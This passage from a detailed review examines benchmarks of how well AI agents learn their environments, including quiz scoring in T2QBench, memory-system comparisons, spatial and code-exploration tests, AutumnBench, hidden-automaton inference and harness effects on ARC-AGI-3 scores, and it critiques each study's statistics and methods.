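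A less surprising explanation is the way the quiz is scored. An agent that completes few tasks has probably seen less of the environment, and "non-answerable" counts as correct on any question for which it lacks the evidence. The breakdown by question type fits this explanation. Qwen3-32B got about 164 more questions right than GPT-5.1, and about 130 of those were on connectivity and direction. Liu and colleagues write in their appendix that agents often fail to reach the places these two types of question cover, and are then often marked correct for answering "non-answerable". On location questions, for which agents usually had the evidence, the two models' scores are less than one point apart.

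A made-up example shows that this effect could explain the whole gap, with Qwen3-32B scoring higher only because it had seen less. Suppose both models answer 45 percent of answerable questions correctly and recognise 72 percent of unanswerable ones. If GPT-5.1 had the evidence for 81 percent of the questions and Qwen3-32B for only 50 percent, their scores would be about 50 and 58.5 percent, almost exactly the published ones. Alternatively, Qwen3-32B may abstain more reliably, which would be a real strength, but a different one from knowing the map. Deciding between these explanations would require each model's coverage and its two accuracy rates.

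The other evidence for the conclusion comes from comparing difficulty levels. GLM-4.6 with full history completed every task in the easy environments and far fewer in the hard ones, while its quiz score changed comparatively little. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that task success mostly reflects the difficulty of the route, since harder environments have longer solutions and tighter constraints. But the average reference solution grows only from 4.17 commands in easy environments to 5.78 in hard ones, which have several times as many rooms. A larger map adds little to these solutions because the solver knows where everything is, whereas an agent without that knowledge has to search. Some of the fall in task success may therefore come from missing knowledge, which would make task success and knowledge more closely related. The quiz score could also have stayed fairly steady because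 the agent knew a smaller share of a large environment but earned more marks for abstaining.

The clearest test would be to take only the runs in which an agent completed its tasks and count the answerable questions it then got wrong. Liu and colleagues instead compare averages over all runs, which can't show that the same agent succeeded in an environment and misunderstood it. Their easy environments come closest to this test, because GLM-4.6 completed every task in them. If its quiz score there was near its overall 52 percent, it either got facts wrong about rooms it had worked in or invented answers about things it had never examined. This makes it plausible that agents can succeed without understanding their environments, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Among the four GLM-4.6 set-ups, those that did better on tasks also did better on the quiz.

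### Memory systems against the full history

All nine combinations of an open model and a memory system completed fewer tasks than the same model with its full history. The losses run from 6.7 to 21.9 percentage points. On the quiz, the picture is less uniform:

| Change in EUS against full history | Mem0 | LangMem | A-MEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | −6.20 | −0.76 | −4.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1.84 | −1.89 | +0.30 |
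| Qwen3-32B | −3.59 | −1.92 | +1.74 |

Most of these differences are too small to mean much. For a score near 50 percent on 1,967 independent questions, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1967}} \approx 0.011,$$

or 1.1 points. The questions are not independent, though, because about 66 of them share each environment, and an agent that gets lost in one will miss many of its questions together. The usual correction multiplies the variance by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of questions per environment and $\rho$ is how strongly results within an environment resemble each other. Even a weak resemblance of $\rho = 0.05$ would multiply the variance by about 4.2 and raise the standard error to 2.3 points. Comparing two set-ups on the same questions cancels some of this error, but how much depends on the individual answers. The losses of GLM-4.6 with Mem0 and A-MEM, and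 perhaps of Qwen3-32B with Mem0, are large enough to take seriously. DeepSeek-V3.2 with A-MEM is ahead of full history by six questions, which is a tie.

Qwen3-32B's gain with A-MEM is also odd, because direction questions account for about 31 of the roughly 34 questions gained, while the location score fell. The agent completed only 41 tasks in this set-up, so it may have seen less and correctly abstained more often. A-MEM could also have helped it organise directions, and the published totals aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

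The cause is hard to identify because each memory system was used both while the agent acted and while it answered. An agent with poor notes takes a different route, sees different things and is then graded against different reference answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that the systems' summaries omit the small details that the quiz covers. Giving every memory system the same trajectories would test this.

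For *AMA-Bench*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected logs of agents working on six kinds of task, including web navigation, software engineering and games. Annotators wrote 12 questions about each log, 2,496 in all. The questions cover what happened and when, which actions depended on which conditions, and how the state changed, including changes not shown in the log. With Qwen3-32B as the base model, giving it the long log was often the best method, and many of the memory systems tested, which included Mem0 and A-MEM, did worse. Zhao and colleagues attribute the worse results to compression that drops information, and to retrieval that looks for passages resembling the question when the evidence may not resemble it.

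This agrees with the T2QBench result and avoids the problem of different routes. However, the two studies share a base model, so they are less independent than they look. Zhao and colleagues also built a memory system that records which events caused which. It scored 57.22 percent, and they report that it outperforms the strongest earlier system by 11.16 percent, so the weakness seems to come from particular designs. Long logs are also difficult for stronger models. GPT-5.2 answered 72.26 percent of the questions correctly.

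After an agent has worked somewhere for months, its full history no longer fits in a context window. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation with 451 handwritten questions about customised websites, including an online shop, a forum and the workplace platform ServiceNow. The evidence is scattered across the logs of earlier agents, which total about 25 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads) in the smaller version of the test and 115 million in the larger. A memory system takes in the logs and passes at most 200,000 tokens to a fixed model, Qwen3.5-9B, which answers the questions.

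On the smaller version, that model scored 1.3 percent with no logs at all. Retrieving excerpts that resemble the question raised the score to 42.8 percent, and adding written notes about each log raised it to 51.0 percent. A system by Wu and colleagues that keeps raw excerpts, notes and a record of state changes in separate stores reached 58.6 percent. Removing the notes lowered its score only to 57.9 percent, but removing the raw excerpts lowered it to 42.3 percent. On questions about fixed features of a site, removing the raw excerpts lowered the score from 66.1 to 28.6 percent. These results are the most direct support for the idea that summaries lose details needed to answer an environment quiz. Notes did matter more in the larger version, where removing them lowered the score by seven points.

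The best results came from keeping the logs as ordinary files and having a coding agent search them. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4-mini, scored 69.9 percent this way, and 74.9 percent with added instructions and search scripts. Without those additions, it took about 177 seconds per question, compared with 27 for the system with separate stores. Part of Codex's lead may come from its model, since Qwen3.5-9B controlled the retrieval systems. Wu and colleagues also kept only questions that at least two of four leading models got wrong without the logs, which partly explains the low scores without memory.

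Some knowledge was hard to extract even from the right logs. When Codex received exactly the logs that contained the answers, it correctly answered 98.6 percent of questions about fixed features but only 51.7 percent of those about "gotchas", the recurring problems that an experienced colleague would warn about. Many questions in the test can be answered only from failed runs, so a memory system that stores only successes could not answer them.

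### Whether exploration is the main bottleneck

Agents in T2QBench did best on location questions in 8 of the 13 set-ups and worst on property questions in 9. To answer a property question, such as whether a chest is locked, an agent usually needs to have tried the object. Liu and colleagues infer that the main problem is too little exploration, because agents learn to finish tasks in as few steps as possible.

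The scores do not support this inference well. An agent that never tried the chest is still marked correct if it answers "non-answerable". Low property scores must therefore come from agents that answered wrongly despite having the evidence, or that answered without it. According to the appendix, both happened. Liu and colleagues themselves explain elsewhere in the paper that, because of the checkpoints, scores by question type reflect reasoning or memory "rather than missing exploration".

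The quiz prompt's conflicting instructions for yes/no questions may also have lowered the property scores. The claim about exploration may still be true, since the agents may well have left most lids untried. The share of checkpoints they met would show this, but that share can't be read from the quiz score.

Ye and colleagues, who measured this kind of coverage directly, also suspect that rewarding agents for finishing tasks makes them explore narrowly. But they add that shallow or repetitive exploration can lower an agent's success on later tasks, because it fills the context with unhelpful observations.

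A better test of the claim gives the same model two sets of evidence, one that it gathered itself and one that a competent explorer gathered for it. *Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in simulated indoor scenes. Each standard scene has three connected rooms with four objects in each. The agent knows the objects' names and the number of rooms but has to find out where everything is. It can turn, look, and walk to objects in view, for at most 20 steps. One version gives it images, and the other gives it rough text descriptions, such as that a chair is near and to the front left. Afterwards it answers questions such as how far and in which direction one object lies from another, or what it would see from a given spot. Each version has 2,700 questions, all scored against the true layout, so an agent that explores little gets no credit for abstaining.

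In the comparison condition, the model received a log from a scripted explorer. The table shows average accuracy for three of the models:

| Model and version | From its own exploration | From the scripted log | Gain | Still missing from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, text | 72.0 | 90.4 | 18.4 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, text | 81.5 | 86.5 | 5.0 | 13.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, text | 65.9 | 73.6 | 7.7 | 26.4 |
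| GPT-5.2, images | 46.0 | 57.1 | 11.1 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, images | 57.3 | 60.5 | 3.2 | 39.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, images | 29.6 | 43.1 | 13.5 | 56.9 |

Every model scored higher with the scripted log, so the models' own exploration does lower their scores. Zhang and colleagues call exploration a primary bottleneck, but their results support that only for GPT-5.2 in the text version, where the scripted log removes about two thirds of the shortfall. In the other five rows, most of the shortfall remains even with the scripted log, so the larger problem is reading the observations or combining them. The GPT-5.2 result also depends on the script. With a simpler scripted explorer that turns around at each location and needs only about nine steps, GPT-5.2 scored 83.9 percent in the text version, a gain smaller than the remaining shortfall.

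In the text version, GPT-5.2 took 11.4 steps on average, more than the simpler scripted explorer, but learned less. Stopping too soon therefore does not fully explain the models' results. GPT-5.2 tended to rush to each door it found before it had finished looking around the room. Three people who tried five scenes of each version averaged 86.7 percent with text and 96.4 percent with images, but so few participants and scenes give only a rough standard.

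In *Theory of Code Space*, Sapunov (2026) had six models explore small generated programs of 27 to 30 Python modules. The agent was limited to 20 actions for opening files and searching, and after every three it had to write down which modules depend on which. Sapunov scored these maps with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the agent reports most of the true dependencies and few false ones.

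GPT-5.3-Codex ended with a score of 0.676 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 0.664. The other four models scored between 0.147 and 0.470, below the 0.577 scored by a simple program that reads configuration files and follows import statements. Yet all six models opened between 11 and 15 files on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened 12, and every dependency in its final report was correct, but it listed only 14 percent of the actual dependencies. Opening too few files is unlikely to explain why it missed the rest.

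Sapunov also varied who chose the evidence for two of the models:

| What the model received | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Files it chose itself | 0.676 | 0.469 |
| Best-connected files, chosen for it | 0.737 | 0.641 |
| All files at once | 0.457 | 0.696 |

Both models did better when somebody else picked the files, which agrees with the result for rooms. But when given all the files at once, GPT-5.3-Codex did much worse than when it picked them itself, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did much better. Sapunov suspects that the full set of files overloads GPT-5.3-Codex. If so, exploring can help a model by giving it the evidence in manageable pieces, and showing it more of an environment won't always improve what it knows. Sapunov describes these results as preliminary. They come from three programs of a single design, with one run per model on each. With so few runs, chance could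 easily produce the 0.06 gain that GPT-5.3-Codex got when somebody else picked the files.

Repeated quizzing also changed the outcome. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.676 when it could still see its earlier maps, 0.538 when it took only the final quiz, and 0.464 when the harness deleted each map after collecting it. Writing and keeping maps apparently helped the model explore. Keeping the maps barely changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's dependency score. A quiz given only after the tasks, as in Task-to-Quiz, avoids influencing exploration, but it can't show when the agent learned or lost a fact.

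### Forgetting and revising

Agents can lose facts while the evidence is still available to them. Zhang and colleagues asked agents to map all observed objects at every step and checked whether each known object's position had become less accurate since the step before. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, positions had become less accurate in about a third of the checks in the text version, and more often with images. The check seems to count any worsening, however slight, so some of these losses may be small fluctuations in the coordinates. In a clearer case, Sapunov found that Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped 12 correct dependencies between one map and the next, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash never dropped one. Sapunov attributes this to some models writing each map from scratch instead of updating the last one.

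Forgetting is a fault when the environment stays the same, but after a change an agent needs to give up old beliefs. To test this, Zhang and colleagues moved or turned four objects after the first exploration. The agent kept its record of the old layout and explored again to find out what had changed. For objects that had moved, they measured how strongly the old belief still pulled on the new one:

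$$s = \frac{e \cdot v}{\|e\|\,\|v\| + \epsilon} \cdot \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|b_{\text{new}} - b_{\text{old}}\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad v = b_{\text{old}} - g, \quad e = b_{\text{new}} - g.$$

Here $g$ is the object's true new position, and $b_{\text{old}}$ and $b_{\text{new}}$ are the agent's beliefs before and after it looked again. The fraction is close to 1 if the remaining error points towards the old position. The exponential shrinks the score when the new belief is far from the old one. $\sigma$ is the agent's usual error on objects that stayed put, and $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. Suppose a lamp moves four squares east and $\sigma$ is one square. An agent that shifts its belief only one square east scores about 0.61, and one that shifts it three squares scores about 0.01. If errors have no tendency to point towards the old position, their scores average out to zero.

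The average was 0.125 for GPT-5.2 and 0.057 for Gemini 3 Pro in the text version, and 0.347 and 0.144 with images. For objects that had turned, the measure was how often the agent still reported the old direction. GPT-5.2 did so in 5.5 percent of cases with text and 68.9 percent with images, and Gemini 3 Pro in 7.9 and 51.1 percent.

Zhang and colleagues call this "belief inertia", a failure to overwrite old beliefs with new evidence. For the turned objects in images, misreading the images could explain much of it. Even when they first saw an object, the two models scored only 33.5 and 43.8 percent at reading which way it faced. A model that can't tell that a chair has turned has no reason to change its answer, and this measure would count that as inertia. With text, where the models read directions almost perfectly, both also identified nearly all the changes, with F1 scores of about 0.98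 or higher. So these two models can revise what they believe about a room when they can read the new evidence. But the task told them to look for changes, and an agent in the middle of an ordinary job may have no reason to look again.

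## Testing whether agents can discover hidden rules

The studies of rooms and code mostly tested whether agents knew where things were and how they connected. An agent also has to know how its environment responds to actions, and a tester can check this without asking it questions. In the three-room game, agent B's ignorance about the keys made it lose when the lock was set to jam on a wrong key. Several recent tests apply this idea systematically in environments whose rules the agent has to discover.

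### Turning a question into a changed environment

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called WorldTest, which has two phases. In the interaction phase, the agent acts in the environment with no goal and no score. It can reset the environment to its starting state at any time, and it decides when to end the phase. In the test phase, the agent acts in an environment derived from the first one and has a goal. The tester tells it in advance what kind of task is coming, but not the details.

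Each task stands in for an environment-level query, a question whose answer depends on the whole environment and not on any one trajectory. An example from the three-room game is "Can the player get the apple without entering the kitchen?" A run that fetched the apple by way of the kitchen doesn't settle this, because there might be another way. Formally, such a query is a function

$$q : \mathfrak{M} \to \mathcal{Y}$$

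from the set of possible environments to a set of answers. WorldTest converts it into a task with a second function,

$$\tau(\mathcal{M}, \xi) = (\mathcal{M}', R, H).$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the environment that the agent explored, and $\xi$ holds the details that the tester draws at random, such as which part of the screen to hide. $\mathcal{M}'$ is the derived environment, $R$ is the scoring rule and $H$ is the number of steps. The tester designs $\tau$ so that an agent scores well if it can answer $q(\mathcal{M})$. The score depends only on the agent's actions, so people, language models and other programs can all take the same test. The test therefore covers the world model that an agent uses to act rather than the one it can describe.

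AutumnBench applies this scheme to 43 small grid worlds. The agent sees a grid of coloured cells, usually 16 by 16. It can press an arrow key, click on a cell, or do nothing for one step, which is called a no-op. Some of the worlds resemble video games or board games, and others imitate things like plant growth. In 17 of them, the same action in the same state can have different results. Each world comes with three tasks, for a total of 129:

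| Task | What the agent has to do | A version for the three-room game |
|---|---|---|
| Masked-frame prediction | Watch a recorded run and pick the hidden part of the last frame from six options | The player tries the iron key on the chest. Which description follows? |
| Change detection | Act in a copy where one rule changes partway through, and name the first step that shows it | At some point the iron key starts to fit the chest |
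| Planning | Bring about a given arrangement, with no resets | Get the apple onto the kitchen floor |

For change detection, the correct step $t^*$ is the first one at which the observations have become impossible under the original rules:

$$t^* = \min\{t \ge 1 : P_{\mathcal{M}}(o'_{0:t} \mid a_{1:t}) = 0\}.$$

An unlikely event doesn't prove that the rules have changed, so the agent has to know which events the original rules made impossible. It also has to take an action that reveals the change. In the three-room version, an agent that never tries the iron key again would not notice it.

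### People and models on AutumnBench

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online, collected 20 human attempts at each problem, and ran five models from 2025 once on each. In a later revision they added Claude Opus 4.6. People scored 90.2 percent overall, compared with 27.5 percent for o3, the best of the 2025 models, and 39.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Percent | Change detection | Masked frames | Planning |
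|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 7.7 | 19.5 | 20.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.6 | 25.6 | 20.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.3 | 25.6 | 14.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 9.5 | 30.2 | 34.9 |
| o3 | 22.2 | 27.9 | 32.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.8 | 44.2 | 55.8 |
| Guessing or random play | at least 16 | 16.7 | 39.9 |

The last row shows what an agent could score without learning anything. On masked frames, a random guess among six options is right one time in six. For planning, Warrier and colleagues ran a program that chose its actions at random for up to 1,000 steps. It reached the goal 39.9 percent of the time on average, more often than any of the five 2025 models. The models probably took far fewer steps, since the whole record of a Claude 4 Sonnet run averaged about 13,000 tokens by the end of the test phase, enough for only about fifty 16-by-16 grids. Planning scores may therefore partly reflect how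 long a model kept trying before it gave up.

The figure for change detection follows from the scoring formula. A report at the right step, or one step before it, earns full marks, and an earlier one earns nothing. A late report at step $t$ earns

$$\frac{1.377}{1 - \frac{t}{t^*}e^{-t/t^*}} - 1.178.$$

An agent that names a step twice as late as it should gets 0.71, and any late report gets at least about 0.2. The random program triggered the change 80 percent of the time on average, so it would have averaged at least 16 percent if it had then named the last step it saw. Three models scored less than this, perhaps because they often reported a change before there was one. A low average could still include some exact detections among many false alarms.

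Many participants seem to have made little effort, so Warrier and colleagues took the unusual step of using the 80th percentile of the 20 attempts at each problem as the score of an "engaged" person. On a problem scored simply as right or wrong, this percentile is 1 if at least five of the 20 people succeed. The models' scores were not calculated this way. A model with a 40 percent chance of solving each problem would average 40 percent from single runs, but about 95 percent from 20 attempts scored as the people's were. Claude Opus 4.6 would gain less than that, because its chances surely vary between problems, and in 12 of the 43 environments no model scored anything on any task. People were probably still well ahead, but by less than the scores of 90.2 and 39.9 suggest.

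The wording of the prompt may also matter. On 24 of the problems, Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 0.26 with the original prompt and 0.06 with a version rewritten by Anthropic's prompt-improving tool. The scores of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed by less than 0.07. Chance could explain much of the difference, because there were so few problems and each was run only once, but a single prompt is still a weak basis for ranking models that are a few points apart.

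Warrier and colleagues also tested a program that had the true code of each environment, so it didn't need to explore. For masked frames, it simulated the recorded actions and picked the option that best matched the outcome. For change detection, it ran the original and changed rules side by side on the same random actions and looked for the first difference. For planning, it searched through possible action sequences, with depth and breadth capped at 10. It repeated each procedure 10,000 times to account for randomness but still scored well below people on all three tasks.

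The program contained the rules, so the people cannot have known them better. They must have been better at using them, for example by planning further ahead than the search cap allowed. A low score on AutumnBench is therefore weak evidence that an agent failed to learn the rules, because an agent can know every rule and still lack a good method for working out the answer.

### Experiments during exploration

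To explain the gap between people and models, Warrier and colleagues compared how they explored. People reset the environment at least once in all 43 worlds. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of them, though the other four models each failed to reset in only 3 to 8. Resets and no-ops each made up about 12.5 percent of people's actions, but together they made up less than 7 percent of each model's.

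A reset allows a controlled experiment. After the iron key fails in the three-room game, a player could reset and repeat the same steps with the brass key. Any difference in the result must come from the key. Warrier and colleagues checked for this pattern by comparing the actions just before and just after each reset. They measured how much of one sequence reappeared in the same order in the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. People averaged 0.64, and the models averaged between 0.19 and 0.36.

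Some of this difference may come from the interface. The version for people ran in real time at three to eight frames per second and recorded a no-op whenever a person did nothing. The models had no clock and produced a no-op only when they chose it. Two stretches in which a person just watched would look almost identical, which would raise the score even though the person hadn't run an experiment. Warrier and colleagues say that testing whether resets help would require an experiment that varies them, for instance by making a model repeat its steps after each reset.

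The models triggered most of the rules while exploring. Each world's code has a list of conditional rules, such as "when the player clicks this cell, it turns gold", so Warrier and colleagues could count how many took effect. People triggered 92.5 percent of the rules, Claude 4 Sonnet 82.5 percent and the other four models between 69 and 78 percent. Models that triggered more rules in a world tended to score higher there, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4. But Claude 4 Sonnet's scores were far below the share of rules it triggered, so missing evidence can't explain most of its errors. Seeing a rule take effect once may not be enough to work out what triggered it.

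In one world, a blue cell moves about at random. Claude 4 Sonnet pressed the right arrow, saw the cell move left, and wrote in its notes that the controls were reversed. After trying the other keys, it concluded that the left arrow moved the cell right and the other three moved it left. The keys almost certainly did nothing. A few no-ops would have exposed the mistake, but the model recorded none in its notes from the exploration phase.

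In the recorded run in the test phase, the cell then moved with no key pressed, and the model wrote that this differed from what it had seen before. It had also concluded earlier that clicks had no effect, but new blue cells now appeared after clicks. Even so, it chose its final answer by matching the cells to the places where the clicks had been, as if the cells had not moved. Warrier and colleagues say that the models often notice such contradictions but still predict from the old rule. They base this on reading the models' notes rather than on a count, so it doesn't establish how common the failure is.

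### Learning a machine exactly

Failures of this kind are easier to count in a simpler environment. In *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?*, Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026) hide a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) from the agent and have it work out the whole machine. A DFA has a finite number of states and moves between them by a fixed rule as it reads symbols. It accepts a word (a sequence of symbols) if it is in one of certain states after reading the last symbol.

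One of their machines has just two states. It can be pictured as a box with two buttons, *a* and *b*, and a lamp that starts off. The lamp comes on the first time somebody presses *b*, and then it stays on:

| State | After pressing *a* | After pressing *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | On |
| On | On | On |

The machine accepts a word if the lamp is on at the end, so it accepts every word that contains a *b*.

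The agent can learn about the machine in two ways. In a membership query, it submits a word, and a program that knows the machine reports whether the machine accepts it. The machine resets to its starting state before reading each word. In an equivalence query, the agent submits a complete description of a machine. The program either confirms that the description is correct or returns a counterexample, which is a word that one of the two machines accepts and the other rejects.

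L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, solves the lamp in six queries. It submits five words and finds that the lamp is off after no presses and after *a*, and on after *b*, *bb* and *ba*. So pressing *a* at the start changes nothing, pressing *b* turns the lamp on, and neither button turns it off again. L\* then correctly proposes the two-state machine in an equivalence query. In general, the algorithm puts two words in different states if it has found a sequence of presses that, when added to both words, makes the machine accept one and reject the other. When it receives a counterexample, it uses more membership queries to find at least one state it had missed. It therefore never needs more equivalence queries than the machine has states.

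TTT, a newer algorithm from 2014, works on the same principle with fewer redundant queries. For a machine with $n$ states and $|\Sigma|$ symbols, and counterexamples of length at most $m$, the upper limits are

$$O(|\Sigma| n^2 m) \text{ for L*} \qquad \text{and} \qquad O(|\Sigma| n^2 + n \log m) \text{ for TTT}.$$

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the same machine in three queries, all equivalence queries. It first proposed that the lamp never comes on and got the counterexample *bba*. It then proposed that the lamp is always on and got *aaa*. Its third proposal, that the lamp is on once somebody has pressed *b*, was correct.

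Menaged and colleagues gave six models 80 random machines with two symbols and two to nine states. The agent could make at most twice as many queries as the better of L\* and TTT needed for the same machine. It succeeded only if it submitted a fully correct machine within that limit. Success here is stronger evidence of an agent's knowledge than success on AutumnBench, because the agent has to state every rule.

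Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 17 of the 20 machines with four or five states, but no model solved more than five of the 20 with eight or nine. The three models that ran without a reasoning step, including GPT-5.4, solved no machines with four or more states. When Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the largest machines, it used about 46 percent more queries than TTT. The query limit greatly affected some models' results. For example, over all sizes, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved no machines when it could make only as many queries as the better algorithm, and 55 percent when it could make twice as many.

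L\* and TTT solved every machine, but mathematicians had already proved that they would, and the budget was based on the two algorithms' own query counts. Their perfect score shows that every task could be solved within the budget, but not how hard the tasks are for a general-purpose learner. Menaged and colleagues tested no people, so it is unknown whether a patient person with pen and paper would do better than the models.

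### Poor questions and poor inference

An agent can fail at this task because it chose uninformative queries or because it drew the wrong conclusion from good ones. In the studies of rooms and code, researchers separated these causes by giving the same model evidence that someone else had collected. Menaged and colleagues instead passed all the answers an agent had collected in a failed run to three older algorithms, RPNI, EDSM and Blue-Fringe. These algorithms are passive learners, which build a machine from a fixed list of accepted and rejected words without making any queries. The researchers recorded a reasoning failure if at least one algorithm recovered the hidden machine, because the agent had then collected enough evidence, and a planning failure if none did.

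All six models had failures of both kinds. Planning failures accounted for most of the weaker models' failed runs but a smaller share of the stronger models' failed runs. The stronger models' failed runs therefore contained the answer more often, and a lack of exploration can't explain the runs that did.

The division between the two kinds of failure is approximate. Passive learners look for a simple machine that fits the data, so they can find the right one even when others fit too. Some failures may therefore be classed as poor reasoning even though the evidence left the question open. A better algorithm might also succeed where these three fail, so some failures attributed to insufficient evidence may be due to poor reasoning.

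In a second check, which needs no passive learner, Menaged and colleagues counted the queries that could not have taught the agent anything. These were membership queries about a word it had already submitted, and equivalence queries that repeated an earlier proposal or contradicted a known answer. For example, after learning that the lamp is on after *bba*, an agent might still propose a machine in which *bba* leaves it off. This is a failure to revise a belief, and a program can detect it without interpreting the agent's notes. Uninformative queries never occur with L\* and TTT, but after about 60 steps they made up roughly 20 percent of the queries by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the most consistent of the models.

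The share rises as runs get longer, and Menaged and colleagues infer that models struggle to organise evidence as it accumulates. But runs on easy machines usually end early, so the later steps come mostly from hard machines, and part of the rise may be due to difficulty rather than length. Comparing early and late steps of the same runs would separate the two effects.

The set-up also made it hard for the agents to organise what they had learned. At each step the model saw its earlier queries and the replies, but the harness discarded the reasoning behind those queries. The instructions also told the model to output only a query, so it could not write a note such as "*b* always turns the lamp on" for later use. It had to work out the machine again from the raw list before every query, whereas L\* and TTT keep an organised record throughout. Menaged and colleagues chose this design to keep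 the models comparable and the context short. It may have lowered the models' performance a great deal, judging by what happened when two other organisations varied the same setting.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released in March 2026. Like AutumnBench, it uses unfamiliar grid worlds with no instructions, but the agent also has to discover the goal. Each game has several levels, and agents score higher when they take fewer actions compared with people. To set the human baseline, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. The foundation reports that people can solve every game, although OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would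 have scored 48 percent.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. By late July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 percent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 percent for OpenAI's next model with the same kind of harness, and 99.9 percent with another.

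The two harnesses differ in what the model gets to keep between actions. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that outsiders can't read. When the conversation gets too long, it condenses the older part into a shorter one. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with both at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it acts:

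| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning usually raised the score with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. This is probably because a model that loses its reasoning after every action has to interpret the game again each time, so it benefits from thinking longer, while a model that keeps its conclusions only has to reach them once. This does not explain why the model did better with no reasoning than with low effort in the Standard harness.

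OpenAI had already offered this explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its engineers found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are better than their official scores, but ARC Prize also found a large gap when it later ran GPT-6 Astra on both of its own harnesses.

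The harness therefore has to stay the same when scores are compared over time. Many reports compare GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses. On the same harness as Sol, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still a very large rise. The gap between Astra's two scores reflects how much the agent keeps of what it has already worked out, since the model's weights and the games were the same. For someone who wants to use an agent, the higher score is the relevant one if their own software also preserves the agent's reasoning.

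The gains on ARC-AGI-3 are large enough that older models' scores on AutumnBench and the hidden machines are a poor guide to what current agents can discover. But these results don't show how GPT-6 Astra would do on either test.

### Solving a game without knowing its rules

An agent can understand part of how an ARC-AGI-3 game works and still lose. ARC Prize read the reasoning of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 alongside their moves and found that they often identified what an action did but not what it was for. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a game in which the player must reproduce a picture with a bucket of paint. By step 4, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified that one action rotated the bucket, and by step 6 that another poured the paint. It never worked out that it had to turn the bucket to the correct side before pouring. In another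 game, it found the right way to rotate and place objects but pursued the wrong target and tracked a progress bar that didn't exist.

Both models also mistook new games for familiar ones. According to besthub.dev's *Why GPT‑5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 Score Below 1% on ARC‑AGI‑3*, a summary of the analysis, GPT-5.5 took the paint game for one about filling a space with sand. The harness may have contributed to these mistakes, since a model that can't see why it rejected an idea is likely to have the same idea again. OpenAI's engineers saw similar confusion in GPT-5.6 Sol and traced much of it to the lost reasoning.

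An agent can also win while believing something false, which matters more for testing knowledge. In a third game, according to besthub.dev, a Claude Opus model completed the first level in 37 steps while wrongly assuming that a click teleports the character. Only later levels exposed the mistake, much as the jamming lock exposed agent B's guessing. ARC-AGI-3 tests the rules better with several levels than it would with a single task, because a wrong rule that works on one level may fail on the next. How much better depends on how differently the later levels use the same rule.

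GPT-6 Astra's results are harder to explain by luck or trial and error. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. An agent that reaches the goal this directly on nearly every level must have worked out most of what it needed to know. It may still hold false beliefs about anything the solution didn't involve, such as an object it never touched.

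The model's notes are more direct evidence of what it believed. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what the controls did, and in which order to act. One line lists the screen coordinates of the controls that lengthen, shorten and rotate the parts of a mechanism. Notes like these are a written world model that a tester could check line by line against the game's code. ARC Prize published a few as illustrations but did not report how many were correct. The highest scores came from the Provider Adapter harness, where the agent's preserved reasoning is less readable than these notes and can't be checked in the same way.

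In a separate trial, GPT-6 Astra could also write and run code. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote one program to find routes, another for the combat rules and a third to model the patrols. A fourth compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. This let the agent discover that it had a rule wrong before it lost the game because of the mistake. A tester who logged those predictions would learn which rules the agent had right, including on levels it won.

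## Testing whether agents can predict what their actions will do

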